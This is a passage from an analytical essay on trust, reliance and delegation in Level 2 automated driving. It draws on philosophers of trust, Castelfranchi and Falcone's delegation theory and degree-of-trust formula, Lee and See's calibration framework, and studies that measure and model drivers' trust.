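| Level 2 car | Reliance only | Reliance only | Reliance only | Trust only if the driver stops checking, which she must not do |
| Oncoming Tesla, driver hidden | Depends on who is driving | Depends on who is driving | Depends on whether anyone stands behind the signal | Same answer whoever is driving |

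The accounts on which only an agent can be trusted agree on almost every case, and they put the Level 2 car in the same class as cruise control. This classification is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a driver who watches the car closely from one who has forgotten about it, because under these accounts neither driver trusts the car.

The last row comes from Kearns. You are waiting at a junction opposite a Tesla with its right indicator flashing. When the light turns green, you can drive straight on if you assume that the Tesla will turn right. But its windscreen is tinted, so you can't tell whether a person or the car's Autopilot software is driving. Most philosophers would say that you trust the driver to signal properly if she is a person, but they would have to say that you trust nobody if the software is driving. Kearns finds this hard to accept, because you behave identically in both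 cases, and concludes that we should be able to trust a driver "human or not".

Even if a self-driving Tesla behaves exactly like one with a human driver, that doesn't settle whether it can be trusted. Reliance alone would be enough to get you across the junction in either case, and a defender of the goodwill view can say that you don't know whether trust is appropriate until you know whether a person is driving. Trusting the car because you assume someone is driving is a mistake similar to chatting to a recorded voice on the telephone. If the Tesla turned across your path, you would have someone to resent only if a person were driving.

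The example also needs correcting because Autopilot is a Level 2 system. A Tesla using it should have a driver behind the tinted glass who is supervising and can overrule it. On Hawley's account, that driver is arguably committed to the signalled turn even if the software switched the signal on. A Cybercab would be a clearer example because it has no driver. Kearns also dismisses the car's designers too quickly, on the grounds that they can't affect this particular turn, even though they determined how the software signals.

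On Nguyen's account, whether you trust a Tesla depends on whether you glance at its front wheels before you go, no matter who is driving. Nguyen noticed how much he trusted other drivers only after one of them lost control on a narrow country highway and hit him head-on. Afterwards, his opinion of the average driver was unchanged and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he couldn't stop being suspicious of them. An account of trust that considers only opinions about other people's goodwill would leave out this change.

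### Why a supervisor cannot also trust

Supervising a car means continually asking whether it is about to do the right thing. On Nguyen's account, trusting it to keep its lane means having stopped asking. A driver therefore can't trust the car in this sense with a task while she is supervising how it does that task, so she relies on it without trust.

The goodwill view leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. Baier calls trust "an alternative to vigilance". Her example is a client who stands over a builder and queries every move. A self-respecting builder may refuse to finish the job, since the client plainly doesn't trust her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example closer to driving, in which someone trusts a friend to drive straight home from work and then secretly follows to make sure. Following the friend seems to end the trust. So a driver who monitors her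 car would not be trusting it even if the car had a will.

Some precautions are compatible with trust. The same encyclopedia distinguishes reducing the chance of a failure from reducing the damage it would do. Parents who lend a teenager the car can still trust him if they buy extra insurance first, but not if they follow him. In a Level 2 car, the seat belt and the insurance policy only limit the damage, so a driver can have both and still trust the car. Watching the road is more like following the teenager, because it is meant to catch the car's mistakes before they cause a crash.

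A person can rely on something without trusting it. Nguyen quotes a manual that tells trail runners never to trust wooden stiles and bridges, however inviting they look. The runner often has no other way across and must put her weight on the wood, so she slows down, holds on to something if she can, and speeds up again on the other side. A driver supervising an automated car needs much the same attitude, but must keep it up for the whole journey rather than a few strides.

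The climbing method may help explain why this is hard to keep up. Climbers come to trust the rope by relying on it many times without anything going wrong, and a month of uneventful commuting trains a driver in much the same way. Boredom shows that the method has worked for the climber, because the rope will hold, but it should worry the driver, because the car has limits she may not have encountered in that month. She also gains less from relying on the car. It steers for her, but she still has to supervise it, so she loses the saving of attention that makes trust worth having.

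### Trusting a little, or for some tasks

The natural reply is that trust isn't all or nothing. Lee and See, whose definition many engineers use, treat trust as an attitude that can be stronger or weaker, so on their definition a driver can have some trust in a car she is watching. Nguyen, a philosopher, says that dispositions come in degrees and that we nearly always trust a thing for particular functions. He trusts his doctor with medicine, for example, but not with jazz. Baier, also a philosopher, points out that we commonly trust people on some matters and check on others. A surprise visit would insult a babysitter, but arranging a telephone call during the evening is sensible with a new one.

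Dividing trust by task works for parts of a Level 2 car. The driver can, and must, take for granted that the brake pedal will switch the system off, because she couldn't supervise if she doubted her means of stepping in. She can also trust the radio and the headlights without checking them. But she can't extend this trust to steering or keeping a distance, because those are the tasks she is there to supervise. The car may fail at either without warning, so she can't stop checking any of the driving tasks.

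A driver might trust the car on a straight, dry motorway but not at roadworks. Kearns set a similar limit for a friend who had passed his driving test in a quiet suburb. The friend borrowed Kearns's car and drove it the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. He may still drive it alone in the suburb, but in the city Kearns goes along to correct him. This arrangement works because somebody knows when they are leaving the suburb. At Level 2, the driver has to recognise when the car is leaving the conditions in which she trusts it, and she will only notice the first cone or missing lane marking if she is already watching the road.

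Because trust comes in degrees, we can ask how often a moderately trusting person checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that monitoring may start to erode trust only beyond some threshold, so a little checking might be compatible with trust. Baier asks about an ally who has agreed to defend one against missiles, and wonders whether evidence that he is doing so "now" means today or this minute. She thinks the timing of such checks is among the really hard questions. One call an evening may be enough with the babysitter. But a car at 130 km/h covers about 72 metres in two seconds, and a driver who looked up only every half minute would travel more than a kilometre between checks. Adequate supervision of a Level 2 car surely requires more monitoring than the threshold allows, wherever it lies.

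Kelsall reconciles trust with supervision in a different way. In his example, a regulator must apply the same rules to three organisations, two trustworthy and one not, so it inspects all three closely. He argues that it can still trust the two because it believes they would do as they should without inspection. A driver might likewise trust her car without contradiction if she believes it would manage perfectly well alone and watches it only because the law and the manual require it. But a Level 2 car resembles the third organisation, which needs the inspections. A driver who regards her supervision as a formality has misjudged the car and will probably supervise it carelessly.

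Another weakness of partial trust is that people can claim it while still trusting something without question. Nguyen illustrates this with Esi, an imaginary memory researcher who studies how fallible human memory is and readily admits that her own must be fallible too. Yet she never questions what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment, so she still trusts her memory. Similarly, a driver may have read the warnings, agree that every Level 2 system makes mistakes, and say she doesn't fully trust hers, yet never wonder whether it will take the next bend.

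## Delegation: what has to be in place before a task is handed over

A driver chooses to switch on an automated system, even if she thinks little about the car once it is steering. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), a paper on which tasks people want to give to AI, contrasts two ways of studying such choices. Researchers who study function allocation compare the abilities of people and machines, while those who study delegation also consider risk, uncertainty and trust. For delegation, the paper draws on Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of Italy's National Research Council, who since the 1990s have tried to specify what someone has to believe and want before handing a task to another party. They were thinking mostly of software agents, but much of their theory also applies to cars.

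### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, hold that people always trust someone or something with a particular task. A task is an action together with its intended result, such as steering so that the car stays in its lane. The person who trusts must have goals and beliefs, but what she trusts doesn't need a mind. A driver can therefore trust a car in this sense, although Baier, Jones and Hawley would say that she only relies on it.

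Her trust consists of several beliefs. She believes that the car can keep its lane (competence) and that it will (disposition). She also believes that she needs the car for this, or is at least better off using it (dependence), and she expects to stay in the lane as a result (fulfilment). If she were trusting a person instead, she would also have to believe that he intends to do the task, won't change his mind and thinks he can do it.

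Some of a driver's confidence concerns the circumstances. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish internal trust, which is about the other party's abilities and disposition, from external trust, which is about conditions that help or hinder. A driver needs less trust in the car itself when conditions are safer. She may think highly of its lane keeping and still not expect it to work on a road with worn markings.

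Castelfranchi and Falcone developed this account against economists and sociologists who reduce trust to an estimate of probability. For the sociologist Diego Gambetta, we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with him. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that, on this definition, the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of business, and would keep it for family, friends and lovers. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would be superfluous if it meant only a probability. In their example, an anxious father whose daughter is going somewhere with a young man asks his son, who attends the same school, about the young man's character and upbringing. He asks for these facts rather than a probability, and he has no interest in the colour of the young man's car. A probability alone doesn't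 show why some facts should change it and others shouldn't. Someone choosing an automated car likewise wants to know whether it recognises a stationary lorry, because that helps her work out on which roads to expect trouble.

### Weak, mild and strong delegation

Delegating a task means including another party's action in one's own plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* breaks the simplest case into six conditions. Four of them make up trust: the driver wants the car to stay in its lane, believes the system can keep it there, believes it will do so in time, and prefers this to steering herself. The other two make up the decision to rely on the system: she makes it her goal to have the system keep the car in its lane, and she stops aiming to steer herself. A driver can trust the system without delegating to it, for example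 if she leaves it off because a nervous passenger has asked her to.

In this simplest case, weak delegation, there is no agreement, request or influence, and the other party needn't know about it. In mild delegation, a term the two researchers use in other work, she influences the other party's behaviour without an agreement. Strong delegation, which they also call strict, requires the other party to know that she is relying on him and to accept the task.

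| Form | What the delegating person does | What the other party has to do | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Counts on something that would happen anyway | Carry on as before | In fog, a driver follows the tail lights of a lorry |
| Mild | Brings the behaviour about without an agreement | Respond | A driver slows down so that an impatient car behind will overtake |
| Strong | Asks, and gets an agreement | Understand and accept | A tired driver asks her passenger to take over, and he says yes |

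After a strong delegation, the delegator and the delegate share ten beliefs, including that the delegate has committed himself to the delegator, knows what she wants, and intends to achieve it for her.

Switching on a Level 2 system is closest to mild delegation. The driver makes the car steer by pressing the button, rather than exploiting something it would have done anyway. But the car has no beliefs to share with her. The symbol that lights up on the dashboard indicates only that the function is on, although it may look like an acceptance.

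*Levels of Delegation* also distinguishes closed delegation, which specifies exactly what the other party is to do, from open delegation, which leaves some choices to that party. Cruise control is nearly closed, because the driver sets a speed and the car holds it. A Level 2 system that follows a route to an address has a very open task, which the driver can't specify more closely because nobody knows in advance when the next lane will be free. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that the more the other party can decide, the more likely it is to do something the delegator didn't expect. This makes mistakes harder for a supervising driver to recognise. If cruise control speeds up beyond the set speed, something is wrong, but an unexpected lane change may be an error or a sensible way around a slow lorry, and the driver has to work out which while it is happening.

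### Who checks the result

Anyone who hands over a task also has to decide who will check that it succeeds. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this checking "control". The word can mislead in a car, because a driver who has both hands on the wheel but isn't looking at the road has given up control in their sense. They list four arrangements for who does the checking.

| Who checks | Example |
|---|---|
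| The party that does the task | A Level 3 car that watches the road and its own operating limits |
| A third party | An employee who rides in a driverless taxi during tests to watch how it drives |
| Nobody | A Level 2 car whose driver is reading |
| The person who delegated the task | A Level 2 car whose driver is supervising |

A Level 2 driver must delegate with retained control, checking the driving herself. She can stop doing so without deciding to, simply by looking at her phone, and then nobody is checking. The delegation she intends may then differ from what an observer would see. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), which concerns work with AI rather than driving, proposes that researchers record the observed delegation. Such a record, or trace, would show how responsibility shifts during a task and whether the user notices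 a problem, interrupts and takes back control. The paper suggests that someone who delegates a great deal but takes back control in time may oversee the AI better than someone who delegates little and inspects nothing.

The same could be true of two drivers, one who lets the car follow a whole route and catches its mistakes, and one who uses only lane keeping but looks at her phone. However, people who work with AI on documents can often correct a mistake late, because a wrong paragraph stays on the screen until somebody reads it. A driver may have a second or two to react.

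### The degree of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone turn the beliefs into a number. For a person X who trusts a party Y with a task τ, the degree of trust (DoT) is a product of three degrees of credibility (DoC), each a measure of how strongly X believes something:

DoT(X, Y, τ) = DoC(opportunity) × DoC(ability) × DoC(will do)

The factors stand for X's beliefs that the circumstances will allow Y to succeed, that Y is able to do the task, and that Y will do it. If Y has a mind, the last factor is the product of X's beliefs that Y intends to do the task and that Y will persist. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and the formula assumes that the values are independent.

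Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, replace the product with a more general function, which need only preserve the ordering, so that stronger beliefs never give a lower degree of trust. They also give a decision rule. X trusts Y with the task if

DoT(X, Y, τ) > σ

where σ is a threshold that is higher for prudent people than for reckless ones. A degree of 0.6 is just sufficient for someone whose threshold is 0.55.

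The paper from 2000 also states the rule in terms of gains and losses. X has the right degree of trust to delegate when the risk she accepts if the task fails is smaller than the utility she expects if it succeeds. The full equation, which the two researchers leave to another paper, also compares alternatives such as giving the task to someone else. They add a limit on acceptable damage that applies however unlikely the damage is. A parent might refuse to let a car steer with her children in the back even though she thinks a crash is extremely unlikely.

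A driver can therefore be overconfident either because she believes her car is better than it is or because she judges it correctly but accepts too much risk. A clearer account of the system's limits might correct the false belief, but it would not change what the reckless driver already knows.

### Same product, different remedy

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Both drivers are certain that their system will act once it is on, so the last factor is 1.

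| | Opportunity | Ability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system on a badly marked road | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| Poor system on a well-marked road | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.891 |

If both drivers have a threshold of 0.95, neither should switch the system on. But if the owner of the good system takes a different road whose markings raise the opportunity to 0.99, her degree of trust rises to about 0.98. The owner of the poor system can't get above 0.90 even on a perfect road, so she shouldn't use it at all. Castelfranchi and Falcone give the difference between improving the circumstances and improving the other party as a main reason for not reducing trust to one probability. Training or encouragement can improve a person, but a driver has to wait for her car's maker to improve it.

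Multiplying ability by opportunity assumes that the two are independent. If "ability" means how well the car steers in all weathers, and "opportunity" also includes the weather, rain is counted twice. One solution is to define ability as the chance that the car succeeds when conditions are within its operating limits, and opportunity as the chance that conditions stay within those limits. The product is then the chance that conditions stay within the limits and the car succeeds.

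A driver also never observes the car's ability separately from the difficulty of the road. After a month of uneventful commuting on a dry motorway, she knows that the car has worked in those conditions, but she can't tell whether the car is very good or the road was very easy until the conditions change.

Neither version of the rule has a separate term for the driver's checking, although it matters a great deal at Level 2. Suppose a stretch of automated driving gains the driver 1 unit of comfort, an uncaught failure loses her 10,000 units, and the system fails on 1 stretch in 1,000. If nobody watches, the expected loss is 10 units and the gain is about 1, so the driver should steer herself. If she catches more than 90% of the failures, the expected loss falls below the gain. If the system failed on 10 stretches in 1,000, she would have to catch more than 99% of them.

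If the driver can still take over, it can be reasonable to use a system that nobody should leave unwatched. But she needs a realistic idea of how well she supervises the car as well as how well it drives, and she learns very little from an uneventful month about how many failures she would catch.

### Willingness without a will

Competence and opportunity are easy to apply to a car, but willingness is harder. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes an experiment in which people's simulated choices about delegating unfamiliar tasks to robots depended on what they thought of the robot's intention as well as its capability. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of 373 people by Cantucci and colleagues, in which competence was the main thing that led people to trust robots with tasks. Both results concern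 what people attribute to robots. Someone who considers a robot's intentions may be mistaken, or may be using "intention" as shorthand for what its makers programmed it to do.

Castelfranchi and Falcone require the person delegating a task to believe that the other party will actually do it. They explain this as willingness only for parties with minds, so a car doesn't need intentions. Its driver must believe that the function is on and will stay on. This differs from a belief about ability, because a system that steers well is no help after it has switched itself off. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's survey, many owners wrongly believed that lane keeping stays on after a gentle steering correction. A driver with that belief could be right about her car's ability and still drift out of her lane.

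The third factor belongs in the formula in this reduced sense, which includes no concern for the driver, even where the car's behaviour resembles it. Some Level 2 cars, for instance, brake to a stop when the driver gives no sign of supervising. *Levels of Delegation* calls similar conduct between people "hyper-critical help", in which a helper abandons the task to serve an interest that the other person had overlooked. A chauffeur who pulled over because his employer was having a heart attack would be giving this kind of help. He would have to understand what she needed, whereas the car needs only a rule for what to do when the driver stops responding.

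Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, expect machines to join in social life, but say a machine would need something like a theory of mind, the ability to learn what others believe and want. A cabin camera falls well short of this, because it can't establish that a driver wrongly believes the lane keeping is still on.

### Whether handing over the driving is a social act

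So far the driver has delegated to a machine, and nothing in that requires a second person. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (the letters stand for multi-agent systems), start with reliance on objects and tools, which they call non-social trust, and work up to social trust, which rests on morality and reputation. One can argue that handing over the driving belongs with social trust:

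1. A driver who hands over the steering becomes dependent on another's performance, which can harm her.
2. She can't check that performance on her own, so she relies on names, promises and reputation.
3. Someone made those promises, and she can hold them to what they promised.
4. Depending on another's commitment is trust in the social sense.

It is hard to deny that the driver depends on the car, and she may be more dependent than she realises. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence* distinguishes actual dependence from the dependence people believe in. A person actually depends on another for a task if she lacks the power to do it and the other has that power, whatever either of them thinks. A driver who has been reading messages for a minute may be sure that she could take over at once. If she couldn't, she depends on the car completely for the next few seconds without knowing it.

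Cruise control is a counterexample to calling such dependence social. Drivers let it control their speed and a fault in it can harm them, but nobody describes switching it on as a social act. The same is true of climbing ropes and lifts. Dependence and possible harm therefore show only that the driver relies on something. Cruise control also has a maker with a reputation, and few drivers could inspect its electronics, so if the argument works for a car that steers itself, it seems to work for every bought product on which someone's safety depends.

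Anyone who buys brakes depends on the people who made them, but automated steering requires a driver to take more on other people's word than cruise control does. She can check cruise control's set speed against the speedometer and learn most of what the system does in an afternoon, but that isn't enough time to find out how a car that turns at junctions will respond to a cyclist on the wrong side of the road.

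### What a driver can check for herself

A supervising driver can constantly check what the car is doing, but her decision to switch on the automation also depends on what it will do in situations she hasn't met. To be 95% sure that it makes dangerous mistakes less than once in 10,000 kilometres, she would have to drive about 30,000 kilometres without seeing one, assuming that mistakes occur at random and at a constant rate. Many people take two years or more to drive that far, and a software update could make the record out of date. Castelfranchi and Falcone think it reasonable to stop collecting evidence when the drawbacks of getting more outweigh what it would add to the decision. A driver reaches that point early, because the most informative evidence is a failure while she is in the car.

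So the driver turns to other people. The sociologist Anthony Giddens used the ordinary car as an example of how much modern life depends on experts whose work we can't judge, in this case the designers of vehicles, roads and traffic lights. Castelfranchi and Falcone include communication, reputation and stereotypes among the sources of trust, along with a person's own observations.

*Transitivity in Trust* explains how such second-hand trust can go wrong. Suppose you trust a friend as a doctor, and she trusts a certain mechanic. You have reason to trust the mechanic only if you think your friend is a good judge of mechanics, and even an excellent doctor may be a bad one. The mechanic may also work more carefully for her than for you because they are friends. An automated car won't treat two owners differently out of friendship, but they may drive it on different roads. If a neighbour praises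 her car after a year on the motorway and you mostly drive in town, you have learned how it performs on the motorway, but little about the opportunity factor in your own case.

The claim about names and promises holds up fairly well, even for an attentive driver, but it shifts the argument to testers and manufacturers. When the driver believes them, she trusts them to tell the truth, and this doesn't make her relation to the car social.

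### Promises with a disclaimer

According to this argument, delegation also requires a promise. At Level 2, manufacturers, including Tesla, do not make the important promise, that the lane keeping will work reliably, because they tell the driver to be ready for it to fail.

Even with a disclaimer about steering, a company that tells drivers to supervise the system takes on other commitments, because the instruction makes sense only if drivers can supervise it. Pressing the brake pedal must switch the system off at once, the dashboard must not show lane keeping as active when it is off, and the company must describe the operating limits as it knows them. A driver whose car drifted in a curve has reason to be annoyed. If she learned that the company had known the system could fail in that kind of curve and kept quiet, she would have reason to feel betrayed, which is the test philosophers use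 for trust in a person or firm.

Advertising can also create expectations that contradict the manual. A buyer who has heard "self-driving" from the company for years has some excuse for thinking that it promised more than assistance, whether or not a court would treat the product name as a promise.

At Level 3, the maker does commit to doing the driving. If BMW's Level 3 system had failed to request a takeover in time, a driver who was reading could have complained that the company had permitted her to read. A passenger in a driverless taxi would have an even clearer complaint, because the company agreed to drive her to her destination when it accepted her booking.

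### Acceptance, the law and the word "trust"

A further objection is that strong delegation requires acceptance, and the car can't accept a task. This is true of the car, but the driver could say that the maker has accepted the task instead, in advance and for all its customers, much as a railway company accepts passengers whose names it never learns. That is a fair description of the taxi and the Level 3 car, but not of a Level 2 car, because its maker has accepted only the duties that make supervision possible and has handed the task of getting safely round the curve back to the driver.

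A supervising driver can delegate the steering to her car even though the law generally still treats her as the driver and holds her responsible for the journey. *Delegation as a communicative act* describes delegation in an organisation as a transfer of tasks, roles, powers and obligations, and a Level 2 driver transfers no obligation to her car. But Castelfranchi and Falcone define delegation by what is in a person's plan. A manager who has an assistant draft a letter and then signs it has delegated the drafting, although she remains responsible for every word. The driver has delegated the steering in the same way, although her legal position requires her to check it.

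Williamson would object to the last step of the argument, from commitment to trust. In his view, a customer who relies on a company has calculated a risk, and calling this trust only confuses matters. His objection has some force for a fleet manager who compares crash rates and insurance premiums. It applies less well to a private owner, who has no reliable crash rate for her own roads and mostly has to judge whether the company is competent and honest. These are beliefs about other people, and they lead to different precautions. An owner who doubts the company's competence can wait for independent tests, while one who doubts its honesty should also discount what it says about those tests.

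The argument holds fully for driverless taxis, and for Level 3 cars within their operating limits, provided that the trust is in the company. At Level 2, the driver's relation to the car itself is a mild delegation with retained control, and it isn't social. She does trust the maker in the social sense, but only for what it has committed to: working controls, truthful displays and an honest account of the system's limits. That commitment doesn't include keeping the car in its lane. A driver who says "I trust Tesla" may have good grounds for believing that the brake pedal will switch the system off, but the company has given her no commitment that would justify looking away from the road.

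## Calibration: matching trust to what the car can do

Because the maker of a Level 2 car doesn't promise that the steering will work, the driver has to judge for herself how much to rely on it. Engineers use the term "calibration" for the match between her trust and the car's ability. They use the word "trust" more loosely than most philosophers do.

Many of them use a definition from Lee and See (2004), a review that draws on research about autopilots, industrial plants and relations between people. *Trust in automation* defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. On the motorway, the driver's goal is to get home, she can't be certain that the car will brake for the lorry ahead, and she will be hurt if it doesn't.

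### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as braking for the same queue every weekday for a month. Process is how it works. A driver who knows her car finds its lane by the painted markings has reason to doubt it on a newly resurfaced road, even if it has never failed on one. Purpose is what the designers built it for, and whether she is using it that way. If they meant it for motorways, a good record there gives her little reason to trust it on a country lane with cyclists.

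These three correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in trust between people. The match with benevolence is the loosest, because the car has no intentions and the driver has to consider its designers' intentions instead.

A driver can also infer one kind of information from another. If she knows that the car relies on cameras, she can expect it to have trouble in low sun before she sees it happen. Lee and See report that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. Most owners see the car's performance every day but learn about its process and purpose only if they read the manual.

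### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. It can lead to misuse, which means relying on automation where one shouldn't. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the system can do, and it can lead to disuse, which means leaving automation off where it would help. Lee and See give an example of each from outside driving. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

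A driver overtrusts her car if she wrongly believes it recognises every stationary vehicle, and she misuses it if she reads messages because of that belief. A driver who knows what the car misses and reads anyway also misuses it, but she does not overtrust it. A driver distrusts the car if she steers by hand through an hour of slow traffic because she wrongly expects the lane keeping to fail there.

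How much harm overtrust and undertrust do depends on the level of automation. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, consider overtrust the more serious danger at the lower levels, where the driver has to catch the car's mistakes. Passengers in driverless taxis don't have to do this, and the researchers expect the main problem there to be that people won't use the taxis.

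Lee and See add terms for finer mismatches, because a driver's trust can be about right on average and wrong in most particular situations.

| Term | What it describes | A driver who falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | How closely trust matches capability | Believes that the car brakes for stationary lorries, which it often misses |
| Resolution | How much trust changes when capability changes | Trusts the car almost as much in heavy rain as on a dry road |
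| Functional specificity | Whether trust differs between the car's functions | Sees that it keeps its lane well and assumes that it handles junctions equally well |
| Temporal specificity | Whether trust follows changes from one moment to the next | Is no more alert than usual while low sun is shining into the camera |

Suppose a car needs correcting once every 10,000 kilometres on a dry motorway and once every 100 kilometres in heavy rain. If the driver's trust falls only from 90 to 85 on a scale of 100, she has noticed that rain matters but hasn't grasped that the car needs correcting a hundred times as often.

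Functional specificity may be hard to achieve. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed by task, so its performance on one was a poor guide to its performance on the next. Yet when a person's final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A driver who trusts a car at junctions because it keeps its lane well would be making a similar mistake, though the experiment did not involve driving.

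Trust is also hard to match to capability because nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph with capability on one axis and trust on the other, but capability might be a number of failures per thousand kilometres, and trust is an attitude. Walker and colleagues accept that researchers on automated driving judge calibration more often than they measure it.

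Even perfect calibration doesn't settle whether a driver may look away, because a car can deserve a great deal of trust and still fail too often to be left unwatched. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision where people can't watch directly. A Level 2 driver can watch the road and has to, so she should supervise at all times and use calibrated trust only to judge where to be most alert.

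### Stated trust, use and readiness

Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is an attitude in this sequence and reliance is a behaviour.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between reported trust, the intention to delegate, actual use, knowledge of the system's limits and readiness to take over. For example, a driver might tell a researcher in the morning that she trusts her car moderately and intends to use the automation only on motorways. That evening she is tired and leaves it on in town. She knows that it can miss cyclists, but she is looking for a song on the screen and couldn't avoid one in the next two seconds. Her stated trust may not have changed all day. A nervous driver, by contrast, might distrust the system but be able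 to take over instantly.

### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which are cheap and can cover several aspects of trust, but the scores are hard to interpret. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) asked 938 people about either police facial recognition or payment by face. Participants rated the nine statements of a trust scale from one to five, and also chose a phrase from a range between "I completely do not trust it" and "I trust it completely". The researchers then matched the scores to the phrases. They treated complete trust as a warning sign of overtrust, but they adopted this reading in advance and didn't compare the scores with how well either technology worked. For cars, the same score could mean overtrust or distrust, depending on how well the car drives.

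*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain their outputs, criticises much of the field because researchers often ask for one overall rating of trust. Calibration is a relation between trust and performance, so it can't be measured from either alone.

A general tendency to trust also does not reliably predict who will miss a failure. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but Lee and See offer this explanation only as a possibility to investigate.

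Eye trackers record behaviour instead of opinions. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Hergeth and others that found a strong relationship between the trust drivers reported and how often they monitored the automation. But a glance is ambiguous. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver looks up and says "I'm ready". The driver may have understood the scene or may only be complying, and the eye tracker would record the same glance either way. Level 2 cars that warn inattentive drivers create a similar problem, because some of the glances researchers count are responses to warnings.

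Takeovers are the most direct evidence of reliance, but drivers have many reasons for them. A driver may switch the system off because she enjoys driving or her exit is near. If she never switches it off, she may be trusting it too much, or nothing may have happened on the road that required her to intervene. Some researchers also measure the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal, but a lorry passing too close can raise it whatever the driver thinks of the automation.

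Walker and colleagues recommend combining methods, such as a questionnaire and eye tracking, and taking measurements both before and during use. They also want researchers to specify whether they are measuring trust, the intention to rely, or reliance.

### A model of changing trust

Some engineers hope that a car could estimate its driver's trust during a drive and adapt to it. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) built a model for this purpose from data on 16 people in a driving simulator at Purdue University. The participants followed a route through a city with several construction zones and could switch the automation on and off freely. At some red lights and stop signs, they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100. Jeevanandam and Jain describe the automation as Level 3, but they told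 the participants to pay attention and always be ready to take control, which is closer to what a Level 2 driver has to do.

The model has three continuous variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: trust (T), perceived risk (R) and mental workload (W). It advances in steps of one second, numbered k. A further variable, d, is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Trust follows the rule

T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c

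where a determines how much of the present trust carries over, b is the effect of a construction zone, and c is a steady drift. Perceived risk and workload follow rules of the same form with their own constants. The model then predicts that the person will use the automation if at least one of three conditions holds:

T > θ_T, or R < θ_R, or W > θ_W

The three θs are personal thresholds. People therefore use the automation if they trust it enough, if the situation seems safe enough, or if they are busy enough to want help. Each person's model has twelve constants, nine in the update rules and these three thresholds.

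This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a = 0.98, b = −0.006 and c = 0.016, and the driver's trust starts at 0.80 with a threshold of 0.70. Suppose also that neither of the other conditions holds, so only trust matters. On an open road her trust stays at 0.80. One second into a construction zone it is 0.98 × 0.80 − 0.006 + 0.016 = 0.794. After 21 seconds it falls below 0.70 and she switches the automation off. If the zone ends after 30 seconds, when her trust is about 0.66, she needs another 16 seconds on the open road before she switches it back on.

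For the real participants, *a* was mostly close to 1 for trust, so their trust changed slowly, while perceived risk tended to change fastest. On average, construction zones lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. The model reproduced all three ratings well for 9 of the 16 people, and for 13 it correctly predicted whether the automation was on more than 80% of the time. The second result is less impressive than it looks because three of those 13 left the automation alone for most or all of the drive, so the fitted model scored well for them without ever predicting a switch.

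Predicting new behaviour was harder. For seven people whom the model described well, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second. Its predictions about the automation were right more than 80% of the time for four of them, but less than half the time for two others.

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), a follow-up with 20 drivers, estimated a range of possible values instead of a single one, and narrowed it whenever the driver used the automation or gave a rating. For 11 drivers, at least 75% of the later ratings were consistent with the range. However, a range can be consistent with the ratings just because it is wide. For one of the four drivers whose later ratings were all consistent with it, the range covered on average 38% of all possible values.

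Neither version has a variable for how well the car drives, so they model trust and reliance but not calibration. In both experiments the automation could complete the whole route without an error, but the participants didn't know this. Their loss of trust at the construction zones may have been sensible given what they knew, but it was a move towards distrust relative to what the car could do. A model of calibration would have to track the car's ability in each situation as well as the driver's trust.

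### A thousand good stops

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S crashed into a van while Autopilot was on. The driver had seen the crash coming and admitted they could have reacted earlier. *Trust in Technology as a Safety Aspect in Highly Automated Driving* (Wintersberger and Riener, 2016) quotes the explanation: "when the car slows down correctly 1,000 times, you trust it".

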